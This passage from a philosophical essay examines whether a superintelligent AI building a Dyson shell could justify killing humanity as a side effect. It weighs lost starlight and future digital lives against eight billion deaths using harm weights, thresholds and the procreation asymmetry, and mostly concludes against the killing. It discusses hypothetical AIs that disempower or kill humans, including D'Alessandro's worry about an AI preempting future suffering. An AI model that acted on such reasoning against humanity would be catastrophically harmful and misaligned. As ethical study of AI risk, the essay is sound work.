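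The relative loss is the right measure in these arguments because the risk of losing everything is also a share of the total. But eight billion deaths are a fixed number, so to compare them with a loss of stars we have to count the lives those stars could support. The affectable universe has at least 10²¹ stars, so Ord's fraction of one part in five billion is 200 billion stars a year, about as many as in a large galaxy. His fraction is compatible with Bostrom's enormous rates because even a tiny share of the stars could support a vast number of lives.

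Ord's rate is more useful for estimating what humanity could achieve if the AI left it alone. Suppose that people would eventually settle other galaxies and use them as well as the AI would, but would set out a million years later. At one part in five billion a year, they would lose about 0.02% of what was within reach. The lethal project's marginal benefit would be that 0.02%, because the other 99.98% of its apparent good would have come about anyway.

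### Keeping everyone alive more cheaply

Sparing people need not delay everything else, although the delay calculation assumes that it does. The AI could ask people where they would like to live while its machines worked elsewhere and its probes left on schedule. Bostrom's rates apply only to delays in steps that everything else has to wait for.

Armstrong and Sandberg argue in *Eternity in six hours* that a civilisation that spans the stars could launch a project to colonise the whole reachable universe relatively easily. They estimate that starting it would take only about six hours of the Sun's energy. In a 2013 preprint they propose dismantling Mercury, which is uninhabited, to build the solar collectors, and calculate that this would take about 31 years.

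Mercury also seems big enough. The educational video channel Kurzgesagt estimates that a lightly built swarm would need about 10²⁰ tonnes of material, a little under a third of Mercury's mass. The Space.com article *How to Build a Dyson Swarm* reports Armstrong's estimate that roughly half of the planet would be usable. So the AI would not need the Earth's matter for its swarm. It might still want that matter for something else, and because the Earth makes up about half the combined mass of the four rocky planets, sparing it would mean giving up a much larger share of the rock than of the sunlight. But the AI could use the Earth last, after people had had a long time to decide what they wanted to do.

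Leaving a gap in the shell is harder than the figure of 4.5 parts in ten billion suggests. The Sun is more than a hundred times as wide as the Earth, and light reaches us from its whole face. For all of that light to get through, a hole in a shell near Mercury's orbit would have to be nearly 900,000 kilometres across. The hole would let through tens of thousands of times as much light as the Earth receives, though the AI could catch the rest with more collectors farther out. It would also have to keep the hole lined up with the Earth and point its waste heat elsewhere. An AI that can enclose a star can presumably manage this, but the figure assumes that it does so well.

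Moving people into habitats could use less sunlight than leaving them on Earth, because most of the sunlight that reaches Earth feeds no one. Yudkowsky points out that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so 800 gigawatts would be enough to keep all our bodies going. That is about two parts in 10¹⁵ of the Sun's output. By Bostrom's figure for digital minds, the same power could run about 20 billion of them, or 2.6 for each person kept alive. Crops turn only around 1% of the light they receive into food, so habitats with ordinary farms would need roughly a hundred times as much power.

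Moving everyone off Earth would take little energy compared with what a Dyson shell collects. Lifting eight billion people out of Earth's gravity needs about 3 × 10¹⁹ joules, which the Sun gives off in less than a ten-millionth of a second. Their habitats would weigh far more than they do, but lifting even a thousand times the people's mass would need less than a ten-thousandth of a second of the Sun's output. The AI could do much of the work while its shell was still incomplete and plenty of sunlight was going uncollected.

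Some people might be glad to leave the Earth. In *Transcript*, one of the futures Yudkowsky considers worth fighting for is that everybody leaves and the whole planet becomes a park. Others would refuse. Moving them by force would harm them, and on Quinn's account it would be direct agency, so the AI would have to make sure they lived well in their new homes.

Uploading people would take even fewer resources. It means scanning a person's brain in enough detail to run their mind as software. An uploaded person would need about as much computing power as any other digital person, so uploading everyone would displace eight billion possible digital people, one for each person spared.

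Uploading is also the most doubtful alternative, because philosophers disagree about whether the person survives. If the scan destroys the brain and the software is only a copy, uploading kills the person. Someone who expects to survive might reasonably accept, and someone who does not might still accept because they value what the copy would go on to do. But consent would not be free if the only other choice were freezing in the dark, so the AI would have to offer something else to those who refused.

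The table applies Bostrom's digital figure to each alternative.

| Way of sparing everyone | Share of the Sun's output | Digital people given up, at any one time | For each person spared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well-made gap in the shell | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 4.5 × 10¹⁵ | about 560,000 |
| Habitats with ordinary crops | about 2 × 10⁻¹³ | about 2 × 10¹² | about 260 |
| Habitats with perfectly efficient food | about 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | about 2 × 10¹⁰ | 2.6 |
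| Uploading everyone | 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 8 × 10⁹ | 1 |

The project has to be compared with its best harmless version, so if an AI could have built habitats, it cannot justify killing everyone by pointing to the sunlight it would lose through a gap in the shell. This comparison reduces the marginal benefit of killing everyone from hundreds of thousands of lives for each death to a few hundred or fewer. The habitat figures leave out air, heating, living space and much else that would increase the resources needed, perhaps by a lot. But a habitat would use as much power as lighting the whole planet only if people needed thousands of times as much power as their crops do.

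The good lost also depends on how long the gap stays open. The deaths would happen once, but the Sun will shine for about another five billion years. A gap left open for all that time would prevent about 50 million times as many century-long lives as one left open for a century. But the people now alive do not need the gap for that long. If some of them would not leave the Earth, the AI could keep it lit for the rest of their lives and then close the gap.

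Keeping even one farmer alive outdoors on Earth would take as much sunlight as keeping eight billion people alive there. If everyone else had left, the AI would be giving up 4.5 × 10¹⁵ digital people to let him stay. That might justify moving him against his will into a well-lit habitat with a farm, but not letting him freeze, since moving him would free almost as much sunlight.

### Whether an AI would pay

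Yudkowsky expects that a superintelligence would not give up even a tiny share of its resources to spare humanity. He compares the Earth's share of the sunlight to $77 out of the $170 billion fortune of the French businessman Bernard Arnault. Arnault would probably refuse if you asked him for $77, despite his wealth. He could easily spend that much on a cookie, but only if he wanted the cookie.

Yudkowsky uses the comparison against people who think we will be safe merely because the solar system is large. He agrees that an AI would leave us alone if it cared about us even "by a very tiny fraction", as he puts it in *Transcript*. But he thinks that making an AI care a tiny amount is basically the same problem as making it care completely, and that no one knows how to do either.

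Yudkowsky is predicting what an indifferent AI would do, not justifying it. If Arnault could save eight billion people with $77 and kept the money, his lack of interest in them would not excuse him. Keeping it would be an extreme breach of the least-harm requirement. Yudkowsky would not disagree, since he thinks the outcome would be terrible.

The AI in the standard case cares about people, so Yudkowsky's reason for expecting a refusal does not apply to it. But it has a better excuse for refusing than Arnault, who would spend his $77 on himself, because it would use the Earth's sunlight to support other people. If those people were already alive and waiting for that power, we would take the excuse seriously, at least when the only way to spare us was to leave a gap in the shell. The excuse is much weaker when the AI could move everyone to habitats and still use nearly all of the light.

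### Bostrom's reserve for humanity

*Deontology and safe artificial intelligence* (D'Alessandro 2024) describes a related proposal from Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose that the true moral theory is a consequentialism that values only pleasure, and that a powerful AI can turn all matter, including human bodies, into "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible. Bostrom would be inclined to set aside a small corner of the universe for human flourishing, even if this meant slightly less value overall.

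The corner reserved for humanity could be large without taking up much of the universe. A galaxy the size of the Milky Way would be one of about 20 billion in the affectable universe, a smaller share than the Earth's share of the sunlight. At Ord's rate, the AI would lose as much by starting three months late. But by Bostrom's figure for digital people, a galaxy of 100 billion stars could support 10³⁶ people at once, so reserving it, like leaving the gap in the shell, would use a tiny fraction of the whole but give up a vast number of possible lives.

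Bostrom does not argue that morality requires the reserve. He says that anyone who prefers it, as he does, does not always put acting permissibly above everything else. That preference may be a good reason for people to ask for a reserve, but it gives an AI that does only what its moral theory recommends no reason to leave one. If the AI accepted the theory in Bostrom's example, it would convert the reserve too.

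D'Alessandro notes that Bostrom doesn't explain his grounds there, and that a later paper by Carl Shulman and Bostrom (2021) gives different ones. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans should go on existing as a hedge against moral error, to reflect moral pluralism, for game-theoretic reasons, or as a matter of realpolitik.

An AI could use the first two reasons in its own moral thinking. If its theory might have left something out, a reserve would protect against that mistake while giving up less than one part in ten billion. The other two reasons seem to depend on what people can offer or threaten. For example, people might be more willing to build an AI that would promise them a reserve, but the promise would protect them only if the AI kept it after they could no longer enforce it.

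Double effect gives the AI a more direct reason to spare people, because it must avoid side-effect deaths when it can do so without giving up too much good. But this reason justifies a smaller reserve than Bostrom's. Eight billion people need somewhere safe and decent to live, which the AI could provide with a tiny fraction of one star's output. They don't need a galaxy to stay alive, so anyone who thinks humanity should have one needs another argument, perhaps that people have a right to a share of the universe.

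## Which benefits can be weighed against killing

Any way of sparing humanity would require the AI to give up something, even if only one possible digital person for each human it kept alive. That loss matters only if creating new people is the kind of good that can justify killing. If it isn't, the number of people the AI could create is irrelevant, because increasing the amount of a good that has no weight against killing, even a trillionfold, doesn't give it any.

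### Goods that cannot justify a war

Hurka thinks that some of a war's benefits cannot help justify its killing. Suppose a country has a just cause for war, and fighting will also lift the world out of a recession, as the Second World War ended the depression of the 1930s. Or suppose the war will speed up research into a technology such as nuclear power, or please soldiers who are tired of training and eager for combat. If the war would kill too many people for what its just cause achieves, Hurka thinks that none of these benefits, though real, can make up the shortfall. In his view, merely economic goods cannot justify killing.

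Hurka counts only the goods in a war's just causes towards its proportionality. The main just causes are resisting an invasion and preventing something like a genocide. Once a country has such a cause, some lesser aims count too, although they could not justify a war by themselves. For example, he thinks most people would have opposed a war fought only to end the Taliban's repression of Afghan women. But once the Taliban had harboured terrorists, the prospect of ending that repression helped to make the war proportionate.

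Hurka does not filter harms in this way. A war is harder to justify if it damages the economy, holds back research or causes soldiers pain, even though the matching benefits do not help to justify it. He compares this to a thumb pressing down on one side of the scale.

In a later essay, *Proportionality and Necessity*, Hurka tentatively counts some economic goods after all, depending on how they come about. If Iraq had conquered Saudi Arabia as well as Kuwait in 1990 and driven up the price of oil, preventing the damage to the world economy would have counted in favour of war, because that benefit would have come from ending the occupation. A boom from wartime factory orders does not count, because it is only a result of the means of fighting.

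Hurka puts no limit on how far away a relevant good may be. He says that if a war really would end all war forever, that would count massively in its favour. So if the AI's new lives are irrelevant, the reason is the kind of good they are, not merely that most of them lie in the distant future.

We cannot settle whether new lives can be weighed against killing by checking whether they are on Hurka's list. His list covers the aims that count in war, but the AI is not at war, and nobody has wronged it. Surgeons and flood engineers have no just cause in his sense either, yet they may sometimes risk killing someone for the good they do. Hurka also admits that he can find no feature that unites the lesser aims on his list, so it gives us no principle to extend to other cases.

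Some philosophers reject the restriction altogether. *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* (2023) defends the "Permissive View" that every harm and benefit counts, but some count for more than others. It argues that we cannot tell whether a war harms an economy on balance without counting its economic gains as well as its losses, and that economic goods are rarely merely economic, since they affect how well people live. It also holds that if the Allies could have foreseen that the Second World War would lead to radar, and that radar would greatly help later generations, this would have been a reason in the war's favour.

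On the Permissive View, the AI could count the new lives it creates as a benefit, and the dispute would be about how much they count. The article also discusses Christopher Eberle's narrower view, which counts only goods to which people have a right. Nobody has a right to be created, so on Eberle's view the new lives would count for nothing. Because these views disagree so sharply, we need to know what could justify killing a bystander.

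### Liability and the lesser evil

*Proportionality and Just Cause* (McMahan 2014) distinguishes two kinds of proportionality. Narrow proportionality concerns harm to people who have made themselves liable to it, usually because they are responsible for a wrongful threat. Wide proportionality concerns harm to people who are not liable to it. McMahan's *Liability, Proportionality, and the Number of Aggressors* has an example of each. If you can stop someone from painfully pinching you only by killing him, you must put up with the pinch, because killing him would be disproportionate in the narrow sense. If the only way to stop a murderer would also kill five innocent bystanders, you must let him kill you, because killing the bystanders would be disproportionate in the wide sense.

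The eight billion people in the standard case threaten nobody, so their deaths must be proportionate in the wide sense. McMahan lists seven things that can justify harming someone. The victim may deserve the harm, be liable to it, have consented to it, or have an enforceable duty to bear it. The agent may have a personal permission to cause the harm, since some people think we may put our own lives first, or a special duty to cause it that comes from a relationship. Finally, the harm may be the lesser evil.

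Most of these justifications don't apply to the AI. Many of the people it would kill are small children, who cannot deserve death, make themselves liable to it, consent to it or take on a duty to bear it. The AI is not defending its own life, and it has no special duty to kill anyone, so it has to argue that killing everyone is the lesser evil.

A lesser-evil justification allows an agent to override someone's right not to be harmed when respecting the right would have substantially worse consequences than infringing it. According to McMahan, this is normally because infringing the right prevents far greater harm to other people, who have rights too. The tactical bomber relies on this justification when he bombs a factory, killing civilians nearby, to save many more people from the enemy.

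The word "normally" allows exceptions, so the AI could argue that its case is one. Since the AI does not claim to prevent greater harm to others, it would have to show that sparing everyone would have substantially worse consequences in some other sense.

### Why McMahan gave up a stricter rule

In papers from 2004 and 2005, McMahan argued that a benefit could help make a war proportionate only if it was part of achieving the just cause or a step towards it. He thought it made no sense for goods of a kind that cannot justify war to help justify one. He has since called the argument badly mistaken, mainly for two reasons.

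A goal too minor to justify killing anyone on its own can still be part of a just cause. A government might censor the press, rig elections, restrict religion and briefly jail dissenters. Perhaps none of these wrongs alone is serious enough to justify rebels in killing ministers to end it. But the ministers share responsibility for all of them, and together the wrongs may be serious enough.

The other mistake was to overlook the difference between narrow and wide proportionality. An invading soldier is liable to harm because of the invasion, but not for the sake of ending a recession he did nothing to cause, so economic gains cannot help justify killing him on grounds of liability. This reasoning does not extend to bystanders, who are not liable to harm for any purpose. Their deaths need a lesser-evil justification, and McMahan sees no reason why that justification should count only the goods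 in the just cause.

McMahan imagines that America's entry into the Second World War had impoverished some British civilians and made others very much richer. He thinks the gains could have outweighed the losses, even if the losers never received compensation. The example compares economic gains with economic losses, so it does not show that wealth can outweigh deaths. McMahan still agrees with Hurka that some goods do not weigh at all against at least some kinds of harm, and he thinks others weigh less than their size suggests. He explains this mainly by what is just when some people gain without necessarily deserving to and others suffer without being liable to.

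The philosopher Frances Kamm, whose lectures McMahan is discussing, counts other goods under stricter conditions. Suppose an army's cause could justify killing 100 civilians as a side effect, but the only effective attack will kill 110 and save 200 others. Kamm is inclined to think the army may go ahead, because it cannot achieve its cause without the ten extra deaths, and because it acts on the condition that the 200 will be saved but does not aim to save them. If the army could achieve its cause by killing only 100, she would not let it kill ten more people in order to save the 200.

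McMahan doubts that the difference between an aim and a condition matters so much. He thinks it is, if anything, better to intend a good result than merely to insist on it as a condition. He also thinks saving 200 people might justify killing ten even if the army had no other reason for the extra deaths.

On Kamm's view, the AI in the standard case would struggle to justify its project. New lives are the project's whole aim, so the AI cannot treat them as an extra benefit that helps justify something it already had good reason to do. McMahan's view is more permissive, because it lets an agent aim at any good that provides a lesser-evil justification. But the 200 civilians in the example are already alive and will die if the army stays at home, whereas the people the AI wants to create are not in any danger.

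### Harm prevented or benefit conferred

If the AI does not build its Dyson shell, the digital people who would have lived on its power will never exist. Unlike people who drown because a lifeboat stays in the harbour, they will not suffer or die. *Causing People to Exist and Saving People's Lives* (McMahan 2013) says that people who never exist cannot be victims of misfortune. Creating them would therefore not prevent any harm to them, but it seems to confer a benefit.

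Preventing harm is harder to separate from conferring benefits than this suggests. McMahan points out that saving someone's life lets them go on having good things, but does not spare them a painful state, since the dead feel nothing. If such benefits could never justify harm, a doctor would not be justified in breaking a patient's ribs to restart his heart. An AI could therefore argue that creating people is equivalent to rescuing them, because both give good years to someone who would otherwise not have had them.

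The reply is that the patient would have lost those years. McMahan judges whether an act harms someone, in the sense that matters for proportionality, by comparing how they fare if the agent acts with how they would have fared otherwise. The patient does much worse if the doctor leaves him alone. We cannot make this comparison for someone who would otherwise never have existed. McMahan concludes that being created can be good for a person, if their life contains more good than bad, but cannot be better for them than never existing.

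Suppose a fertility clinic can help a couple have five children only by using a procedure that releases a gas that will kill a neighbour. Almost everyone would forbid the procedure, even if the children would have excellent lives. We would be less sure about forbidding it if the same gas were an unavoidable by-product of making a drug to save five dying children. The number of good years gained could be the same in both cases, so we seem to be responding to the difference between saving people and creating them.

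An AI could accept all this and still claim that a universe without the new lives would be worse, though not worse for anyone. McMahan (2009), in *Asymmetries in the Morality of Causing People to Exist*, calls this kind of value impersonal and suggests that the diversity of species may have it. If impersonal value counts, the AI could argue that sparing humanity would have substantially worse consequences, and that killing everyone is therefore the lesser evil.

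But this makes the AI's justification quite unlike the tactical bomber's. McMahan argues that someone who creates a person cannot be acting for that person's sake, because the person does not exist at the time of the choice. A bomber who kills bystanders while stopping a massacre can at least tell their families who would have died otherwise. The AI could only say that the universe now contained more happiness, and the eight billion people it killed would not have died for anyone's sake.

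### The procreation asymmetry

The AI's case would fail if there were no reason to create happy people, and many people believe there is none. According to the procreation asymmetry, we have a reason not to create a person whose life would be miserable, but the happiness a person would have is not by itself a reason to create them. McMahan (2024), in *Thou Shalt Not Create; But If Thou Dost, Thou Shalt Kill?*, attributes this view to most people, or at least to most secular people in the West. The asymmetry would explain why we do not blame couples who choose to have no children, however happy the children would have been.

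The main argument for the asymmetry is that creating someone whose life is miserable is bad for a person who exists as a result, whereas deciding not to create a happy person wrongs nobody.

McMahan makes a related point with a choice between two options. We can allow a person who will be born anyway to live to 80 instead of 60, or we can ensure that the next person created is someone who will live to 80 instead of somebody else who would live to 60. If we choose the longer-lived newcomer, the first person dies at 60 and can truthfully think that we could have given him twenty more years without making things worse for anybody who ever lives. McMahan calls this a bitter thought. If we extend the first person's life instead, the newcomer will live only to 60, but he has nothing to be bitter about, because otherwise he would never have lived.

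In the standard case, eight billion people could have that bitter thought if the AI built the lethal shell, but if it built a harmless one, the digital people it had not created would have no thoughts about it.

But the argument about victims is also a problem for the half of the asymmetry that everyone wants to keep. If we decide not to create a miserable person, that person is not better off, because they never exist. So if only effects that are better or worse for somebody mattered, our only reason to avoid creating a person whose life was nothing but suffering would be the effect on other people. McMahan thinks no view that implies this can be true.

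A defender of the asymmetry can say that a miserable life is bad for the person who has it, even though it is not worse for them than never existing. But then, as McMahan argues in *Compensation for Wrongful Life*, a happy life should be good for the person who has it in the same way. The main objection to the asymmetry is that if the badness of a life is a reason not to create it, its goodness seems to be a reason to create it.

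The asymmetry also makes it hard to explain why having children is permissible. Every life contains some pain. If the good things in a child's life counted for nothing, its pains would be a reason against having the child, and nothing in that life could offset them. Defenders of the asymmetry must therefore hold that the good things in a life can cancel out the bad but cannot provide a reason to start the life. McMahan calls this assumption strikingly ad hoc. He finds the asymmetry intuitively compelling, but in 2008, 27 years after first writing about it, he said he still could not justify it.

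Pleasures also cancel pains only within a single life. The pleasures of the AI's digital people might make up for their own pains, but not for the deaths of eight billion others.

McMahan considers replacing the asymmetry with a weaker version, which he calls the Weak Asymmetry. Most people think the reason not to harm someone is stronger than the reason to benefit them by the same amount. If creating a miserable person is a kind of harm and creating a happy one is a kind of benefit, then there is a reason to create happy people, but it is weaker than the reason not to create miserable ones.

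For an AI, discounting the benefit of creating people is very different from excluding it. Suppose creating a person counts for a thousandth (an invented figure) as much as saving one. By Bostrom's estimate for digital minds, leaving a gap in the shell would prevent the creation of about 560,000 possible people for each human spared, which after the discount still counts as much as saving 560 people. Building habitats with ordinary farms would prevent the creation of about 260 possible people for each human, which counts as much as saving about a quarter of a person. So the discount would defeat the AI's argument if it could build habitats, but perhaps not if it could only leave a gap.

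An AI that accepted the full asymmetry might have to abandon a Dyson shell even if building it killed nobody. If the shell supported 10²⁵ digital people and one in a billion of them was miserable, the misery of 10¹⁶ people would count against the project, and the happiness of all the others would not count in its favour. Some readers will admire such caution, while others will take this result as a sign that the asymmetry is wrong.

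The full asymmetry also rules out a familiar argument against human extinction. Writers such as Bostrom and Ord worry about extinction largely because of all the future people who would never live. But our descendants are merely possible people, like the AI's digital people, so if possible happy lives count for nothing, neither group's happiness can be weighed. The eight billion deaths would still count in full, and they would be enough to condemn a project with no relevant good to weigh against them.

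We could reject the AI's project without the asymmetry, by accepting that there is a real reason to create happy people but denying that anyone may kill for it. Similarly, we think great art is worth making and spend public money on it, but nobody thinks we may kill people to produce it. This position suits people who care about the far future, because they can work hard to ensure that future generations exist without conceding that an AI may kill the present one. But they would have to say that the restriction holds however many happy lives are at stake, and whether this is believable depends on how benefits to different people add up.

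### Projects that would do a different kind of good

The AI has a stronger case if its project would help beings who already exist. Suppose that trillions of creatures on a distant planet are in constant agony, and that only the power of a full Dyson shell could help them in time. The project would then prevent enormous harm to creatures who would be worse off without it, so the AI could appeal to the lesser-evil justification in its usual form.

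The case is less clear when the suffering creatures do not exist yet and the project would prevent them from ever existing. The asymmetry counts this as a reason in favour of the project, although nobody would be better off as a result. An AI could exploit this by predicting that some of our descendants would be miserable and counting the prevention of their lives in the project's favour, while ignoring the much larger number who would be happy. However, the AI would prevent those miserable lives only by killing the descendants' ancestors. If preventing them were one of the goods it was pursuing, the deaths would be a means to that good, and double effect would forbid the project.

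Suppose that trillions of digital people are already living on computers that are about to lose power. If these people are conscious and want to go on living, they would lose as much as a drowning passenger does, and rescuing them would be a relevant good. As with McMahan's soldiers, the AI could not use this argument if it had caused the emergency itself. Digital people may also be easier to rescue than humans, because a computer might be able to store a mind and restart it later without harming the person. Under the least-harm requirement, the AI would then have to pause them all while it found the humans somewhere safe to live.

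People who have not been born yet can matter just as much as people alive today, if they will be born whatever the AI does. Suppose a distant colony will be founded in any case, and a disaster will kill its inhabitants a century later unless the AI builds its shell. McMahan argues that we have no good reason to care less about extending a future person's life than about extending an existing person's by the same amount, just as we have no good reason to care less about people who live far away. Saving the colonists would therefore count. The new people in the standard case are different because the AI's choice determines whether they ever exist.

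A project that kills everyone alive cannot be justified by curing them, unless they would have died sooner without it. Suppose that a plague will kill all of humanity within a year, that the AI needs a full shell to produce the cure, and that the shell will kill everyone ten years later. Everyone would gain nine years from the project. McMahan discusses a milder case of Kamm's in which an air raid on a munitions store reduces the local food supply but also scares off criminals who would have murdered all the local people. He thinks we can say either that the raid does not harm them, or that it harms them but prevents a greater harm to the same people. He calls the second description a compensated harm justification. The AI could use either description if there were no way to produce the cure without the deaths.

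| What the project does | Would anyone be worse off without it? | Can this good be weighed against the deaths? |
|---|---|---|
| Creates vast numbers of happy people | No | Not under the asymmetry or the usual lesser-evil justification. At a discount under the Weak Asymmetry |
| Ends the agony of existing creatures | Yes | Yes |
| Prevents miserable creatures from ever existing | No | Yes under the asymmetry, unless the deaths are the means |
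| Rescues existing digital people | Yes, if they are conscious | Yes, unless the AI caused the emergency |
| Saves people who will be born anyway | Yes | Yes |
| Cures everyone of a plague, then kills them years later | Yes | Yes, because the same people gain more than they lose |

In the variants that pass, the AI may weigh the good against the deaths, but the good might still be too small to justify them.

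### Roads and dams

Ordinary life seems to contradict the idea that economic goods cannot justify killing. A government that builds a motorway knows that some people will die on it, and may build it mainly to speed up transport. Some workers die building dams, and a few dams collapse and kill people downstream. Governments accept these deaths as side effects, and most of us do not think they should stop building. If cheaper transport and electricity can justify some deaths, perhaps the far greater goods of the AI's project can justify eight billion.

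Part of the answer is that roads and dams do more than make people richer. Ambulances use roads, and dams may prevent floods and provide clean water. *Proportionality in cyberwar and just war theory* points out that economic gains themselves affect people's wellbeing. But this cannot be the whole answer, because we would also build a road that only took tourists to a beach, even though some of them would die on it.

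Another difference is that most road deaths also depend on drivers' choices. Hurka thinks that civilians who voluntarily shield a military target arguably take on some of the responsibility for their own deaths. Perhaps drivers do something similar when they decide that a journey is worth the risk. In the standard case, the AI's victims make no choice that contributes to their deaths. However, a child in the back seat does not choose to take the risk either, nor does a pedestrian hit by a car on the pavement. Hurka can find no argument that settles how far other people's choices reduce our responsibility for a bad result.

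The most promising reply is that, before anyone knows who will die, each person at risk can expect to benefit. Suppose, with an invented figure, that a country's roads give each resident a one in 100,000 chance of dying each year, but let everyone get to jobs, schools and hospitals they otherwise couldn't reach. The roads are worth the risk for each person, even a child in the back seat. In the standard case, each person at risk is certain to die, and all the benefits go to others.

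This reply also explains why we object to some dams. If a dam would flood a valley and send all its power to a distant city, the people of the valley would be harmed and get nothing. We think the government must move them somewhere decent and compensate them, and may not drown those who refuse to leave, however much electricity the city would gain.

But the reply depends on not knowing who will die. Suppose an engineer learns that if work on a bridge continues, a particular worker will certainly fall to her death. She has benefited from bridges all her life, but most of us would stop the work until she was safe. This should worry anyone who defends roads, because a superintelligence might be able to predict many accidents that look random to us. The reply does not help the AI in the standard case, which already knows that everyone will die.

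The AI could try to make its project more like a road by giving people a share of the benefits. Suppose it enters everyone in a lottery in which one person in a thousand will survive and live happily for a million years, and everyone else will die when the shell goes up. On average, each person can expect a thousand more years of life, far more than any of us can expect now. Hardly anyone would want to take part, and it would be monstrous to force people to. So each person must gain on average, and the risk must also be one that people could reasonably accept, as most of us accept the risk of driving to work.

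A more ambitious version asks people to imagine that they do not know who they are. With 10²⁵ digital people and eight billion humans, their chance of being human would be less than one in a thousand trillion, and the shell would look much safer than any road. But nobody is in that position. Possible people are not waiting to find out whether they will be born, and those whom the AI never creates have not lost a bet. The eight billion people alive now never had a chance of being anyone else, so they have not shared in the benefits, and all of them would die.

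## How many future lives could outweigh eight billion deaths

On the view that we may not kill in order to create happy people, the AI has nothing to weigh against eight billion deaths. If possible lives do count in the project's favour, the AI must still show that there are enough of them to outweigh the deaths, and how many is enough depends on how it compares a possible life with a death.

### Giving harm extra weight

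Most people think it is worse to cause a death than to fail to provide a life, but few think causing a death could never be justified. D'Alessandro calls the usual compromise moderate deontology. On this view, the reasons against harming someone are much stronger than the reasons for benefiting someone to the same degree, but not infinitely stronger. We may not kill one person to save another, but perhaps we may kill one to save a million.

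The harm weight w states this idea as a formula. If an act causes harm H and brings benefit B, it meets the proportionality condition when

B ≥ w × H

B is the marginal benefit, the good the AI gains over its best harmless alternative. For simplicity, we can treat a new life as a benefit the same size as the harm of a death. H is then 8 × 10⁹, and the condition blocks the project only if w is greater than B divided by 8 × 10⁹.

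Suppose sparing people would delay everything else by a century. By Bostrom's cautious estimate of how many people our supercluster could support, the delay would lose 10²³ future lives, so the weight w on each killing, relative to a lost future life, would have to exceed about 10¹³ to block the project. By his estimate for digital people, the delay would lose 10³⁸ lives, and w would have to exceed about 10²⁸. Someone who would kill one person to save a million gives each killing a weight of at most a million, which is more than ten million times too small even by the cautious estimate.

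A weight of 10¹³ is also unbelievable in itself. It would forbid diverting a trolley onto one person to save everyone else on Earth, or even the people of a thousand Earths. So no ordinary finite weight can block the project if the AI really has to choose between eight billion people and a century of settling the stars.

Ordinary weights protect people much better when sparing them means giving up fewer future lives. If the AI could house everyone in habitats with ordinary farms, it would give up about 260 possible digital people for each human, and any weight above 260 would forbid the killing. An AI with a weight of 1,000 would house everyone if its probes could leave on schedule, but kill everyone if they had to wait a century. This is an uncomfortable feature of the weighted sum, because our survival would depend on engineering even though the AI's respect for human life was the same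 in both cases.

One response is to make the weight enormous anyway and accept what it implies in the trolley case. But the weight would apply to every harm the AI causes, and someone who creates a person helps to cause whatever pain that person feels. At a weight of 10¹³, it would take more than 300,000 years of equally intense pleasure to outweigh one second of pain. Such a large weight would count against even a harmless shell, and against having children, as the full procreation asymmetry does.

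Mogensen and MacAskill (2021) extend this argument, as D'Alessandro reports. Almost anything we do slightly changes when people conceive children, and so which people are born. We therefore help to cause all the harms those people will ever suffer, and if harms count for far more than benefits, we should do as little as possible. Mogensen and MacAskill present this conclusion as a problem for people who give harm extra weight, not as a recommendation.

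D'Alessandro worries that an AI might act on such arguments. If it expected people to use it to fill the galaxy with new minds, it might kill or disable everyone first, because ten billion deaths would seem far less bad than letting 10²³ or 10³⁸ people be born to suffer. Double effect would forbid this, since the deaths would be a means of stopping people from creating those minds. But an AI that gave harm enormous weight without following double effect could be more dangerous than one that gave it modest weight.

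D'Alessandro thinks Unruh (2023) correctly answers the argument for doing nothing. On Unruh's view, causing harm is worse than allowing it only when the act raises someone's risk of harm, as judged in advance. A lethal Dyson shell raises everyone's risk of death to certainty, so the full weight against causing harm would apply. Conceiving a child on Tuesday instead of Wednesday arguably raises nobody's risk. The view therefore allows a large weight without paralysis, but it doesn't make a weight of 10¹³ more plausible.

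D'Alessandro also considers lowering the weight, perhaps to two, so that having children is clearly permissible. But the lower the weight, the more the theory resembles consequentialism, the view that the right act is the one with the best outcome. A weight of two would also let the AI kill everyone rather than build the habitats.

### Thresholds and the side-effect label

Threshold deontology forbids killing until the consequences of obeying the ban become bad enough, and from then on the consequences determine whether killing is permitted. If the threshold is a million lives, an agent may not kill one person to save 999,999, but once a million lives depend on the act, he weighs lives lost against lives saved one for one.

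A threshold view protects people less than a weighted sum does when there are very many victims. The AI's project is far past any threshold that people are likely to name, so a simple version of the view would allow it to kill eight billion people to gain nine billion. A harm weight of only 1.2 would forbid that. The threshold could instead rise in proportion to the number of victims, but it would then be equivalent to a harm weight.

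A threshold deontologist might object that the threshold applies only to disasters, and that it is not a disaster if strangers never come into existence. That objection is about which goods are relevant, and we assume here that the AI has already answered it.

Classifying the deaths as side effects makes them even easier for the AI to justify. A threshold has to be high because it marks the point at which a ban no longer applies. Double effect does not ban side-effect deaths, so the AI can weigh them against future lives without first meeting a threshold.

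On the secular versions, classing a death as a side effect lowers its harm weight instead. Suppose, with invented figures, that the weight is 100 for a side-effect death and 10,000 for an intended one. If housing each human meant giving up 260 possible people, an AI could justify letting the humans freeze but not killing them on purpose.

### Adding only claims of similar size

Under a weighted sum, tiny benefits can also justify any harm if there are enough of them. Suppose a full shell would give each of 10²⁵ digital people who already exist one extra second of pleasure. Together they would gain about 3 × 10¹⁷ years of pleasure, roughly a million times the years that eight billion people would lose if each lost forty. Hardly anyone thinks a second of pleasure each could justify killing eight billion people.

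Limited aggregation is meant to prevent results like this. Many people would save a large number from being permanently bedridden rather than save one person from death, but they would save the one person rather than spare any number of people a very minor harm. Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, explains both judgments with a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone whose wellbeing is at stake has a claim, which is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. We ignore any claim that is too weak compared with the strongest claim competing with it, then satisfy the greatest total of the remaining claims.

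This needs a test for when a claim is too weak to count against a life. Voorhoeve (2015), in *Why One Should Count only Claims with which One Can Sympathize*, asks whether the person making the claim would be entitled to put it ahead of a stranger's life. A man about to be paralysed may use his own resources to save himself instead of a dying stranger, although saving the stranger would be admirable. So claims to avoid paralysis can be added up against a life. Claims to avoid a headache cannot, because nobody may let a stranger die to avoid one.

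In an online survey that Voorhoeve reports, 64% of 532 people gave this pattern of answers to questions about paralysis and headaches. Another 31% would have saved the one life in both cases, however many people were on the other side. Most respondents were philosophy students or members of a philosophers' mailing list, and he thinks people interested in the question were probably overrepresented.

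Voorhoeve discusses only public action to relieve natural harms, so applying his principle to killing goes beyond what he claims. But if we should leave any number of headaches untreated to save a man, we surely should not kill him to treat them. The principle would therefore forbid the shell that provides an extra second of pleasure, however many digital people there were.

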